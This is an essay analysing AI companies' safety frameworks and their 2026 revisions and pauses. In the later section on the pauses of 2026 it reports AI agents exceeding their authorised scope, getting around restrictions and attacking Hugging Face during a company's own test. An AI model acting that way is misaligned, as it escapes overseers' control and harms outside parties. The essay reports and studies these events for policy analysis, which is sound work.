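In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which had investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had removed Sam Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. His removal was therefore not a test of a safety threshold. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are largely compatible, since a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it.

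The episode shows that a board's legal power may not be enough when the staff can all move to a rival. Employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. If the directors had explained themselves and could have pointed to a published threshold and a failed test, they might have kept more of the staff on their side. The Preparedness Framework would help with this because it entitled directors to monthly risk reports without having to ask for them, but it could not stop employees from leaving.

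### How company policies became law

Schuett and colleagues had described a simple path from company practice to law, in which companies try different methods, the best ones become accepted practice, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators make them compulsory.

The idea of a written safety policy spread quite quickly. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, and the same month 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to write one. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice later made such frameworks a requirement. Explaining the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says the principles behind the voluntary policies helped inform all three. Anthropic is judging its own influence, but the requirements closely resemble the policies. The policies also made it hard for the industry to argue that such a requirement was impossible to meet.

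Anthropic also says that its policy made its staff take safeguards more seriously. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. Some other companies then adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons.

The laws mostly copied the form of these policies and left the content to the companies. SB 53, for example, does not specify which capability should make a developer stop. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so California cannot necessarily enforce a promise in the company's voluntary policy.

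### How easily a company can change its policy

Both companies relaxed their policies before 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed testing gives worse results. On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated that standard for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Either change may have been sensible, but Anthropic relaxed each rule at about the time it had to follow it.

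OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category and said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The biggest change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with separate lists of what the company would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do.

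Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could often show that a model was near a threshold but not whether it had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and better models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Third, some of the security needed at higher levels was more than any company could provide alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

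Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which clarified the new text in April, commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. "Highly capable" roughly means able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
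2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If Anthropic trains such a model while a rival with poor safeguards is a month behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause, but the 2023 policy would have required one if Anthropic's safeguards were not ready. People most wanted that requirement to hold in this situation, a close race with a careless rival.

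Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That could well be true, but Anthropic had expected competition. In 2023 it planned to fund a pause during which others might catch up, and it allowed an exception only in something close to a global emergency. An if-then promise is valuable because a company makes it before knowing how hard it will be to keep. Anthropic withdrew this one after learning more about that difficulty, but before it had to act on the promise.

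Anthropic was at least open about the decision. It says it considered keeping the pledge and defining the higher levels so loosely that it would never have to pause, but rejected that option. The new policy is also stricter in some ways. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. About once a year, an outside organisation will check whether the company followed its own procedures.

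Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Version 3.2 let the trust request a review in other cases and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months. Several of the changes were clarifications or improvements, but it is difficult for outsiders to hold a company to a rule that changes this often.

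### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were both pausing work six months after Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's pauses were larger. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and from reports by Reuters, Axios and the Associated Press.

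| 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Says it cannot rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model is critical for cyberattacks; pauses internal work on Astra that lacks stronger controls |
| 18 August | Announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks; keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Starts the largest run |
| 1 September | Classifies Astra as critical, a first for any of its models |
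| 3 September | Begins to release Astra |
| By 25 September | Pauses other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that it has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The critical threshold led OpenAI to tighten its controls before it was sure that Astra had crossed the line, which is what a cautious policy should make a company do. OpenAI then released a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks and, according to Axios, limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could have released Astra only if safeguards had brought its risk down from critical to medium. The 2025 revision replaced the medium level with a test of whether safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra would have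 passed the original test.

OpenAI's later decisions had little to do with capability thresholds. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The September pause followed incidents in which agents got around restrictions, although news reports disagree about which incident prompted it. In 2023 both companies had mainly asked what a model could do, and OpenAI had demanded dependable evidence of a model's behaviour only when the risk was critical.

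OpenAI's decision to shelve a flagship model was expensive, and it shows that a company may hold back a product even when the law doesn't force it to. But OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and while it faced a Senate inquiry and questions from the European Commission, so it is hard to know how much the framework influenced the decision. The framework had also failed to prevent the attack, which happened during one of the company's own tests. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and the company itself judges whether it has met that condition.

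### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would match it.

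Both 2023 policies let a company decide whether its own model had crossed a threshold. Embedded evaluators could address this weakness, because they could watch the training and read the internal test results instead of relying on a summary the company had approved. METR had shown the value of such access in August, when it published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

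It is unclear whether either company has yet let an embedded evaluator in. The September accord with the White House led to a firmer deadline of 31 December 2026, but that deadline is for hiring external auditors. A company could meet it with an auditor who checks its controls from time to time and is not present when staff decide whether to continue a training run.

The terms of access will matter as much as the date. Anthropic already has fairly good rules for external reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, their organisation should not depend entirely on AI developers for its income, and they can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. An embedded evaluator would need the same independence, and some protection against being removed after an unwelcome finding.
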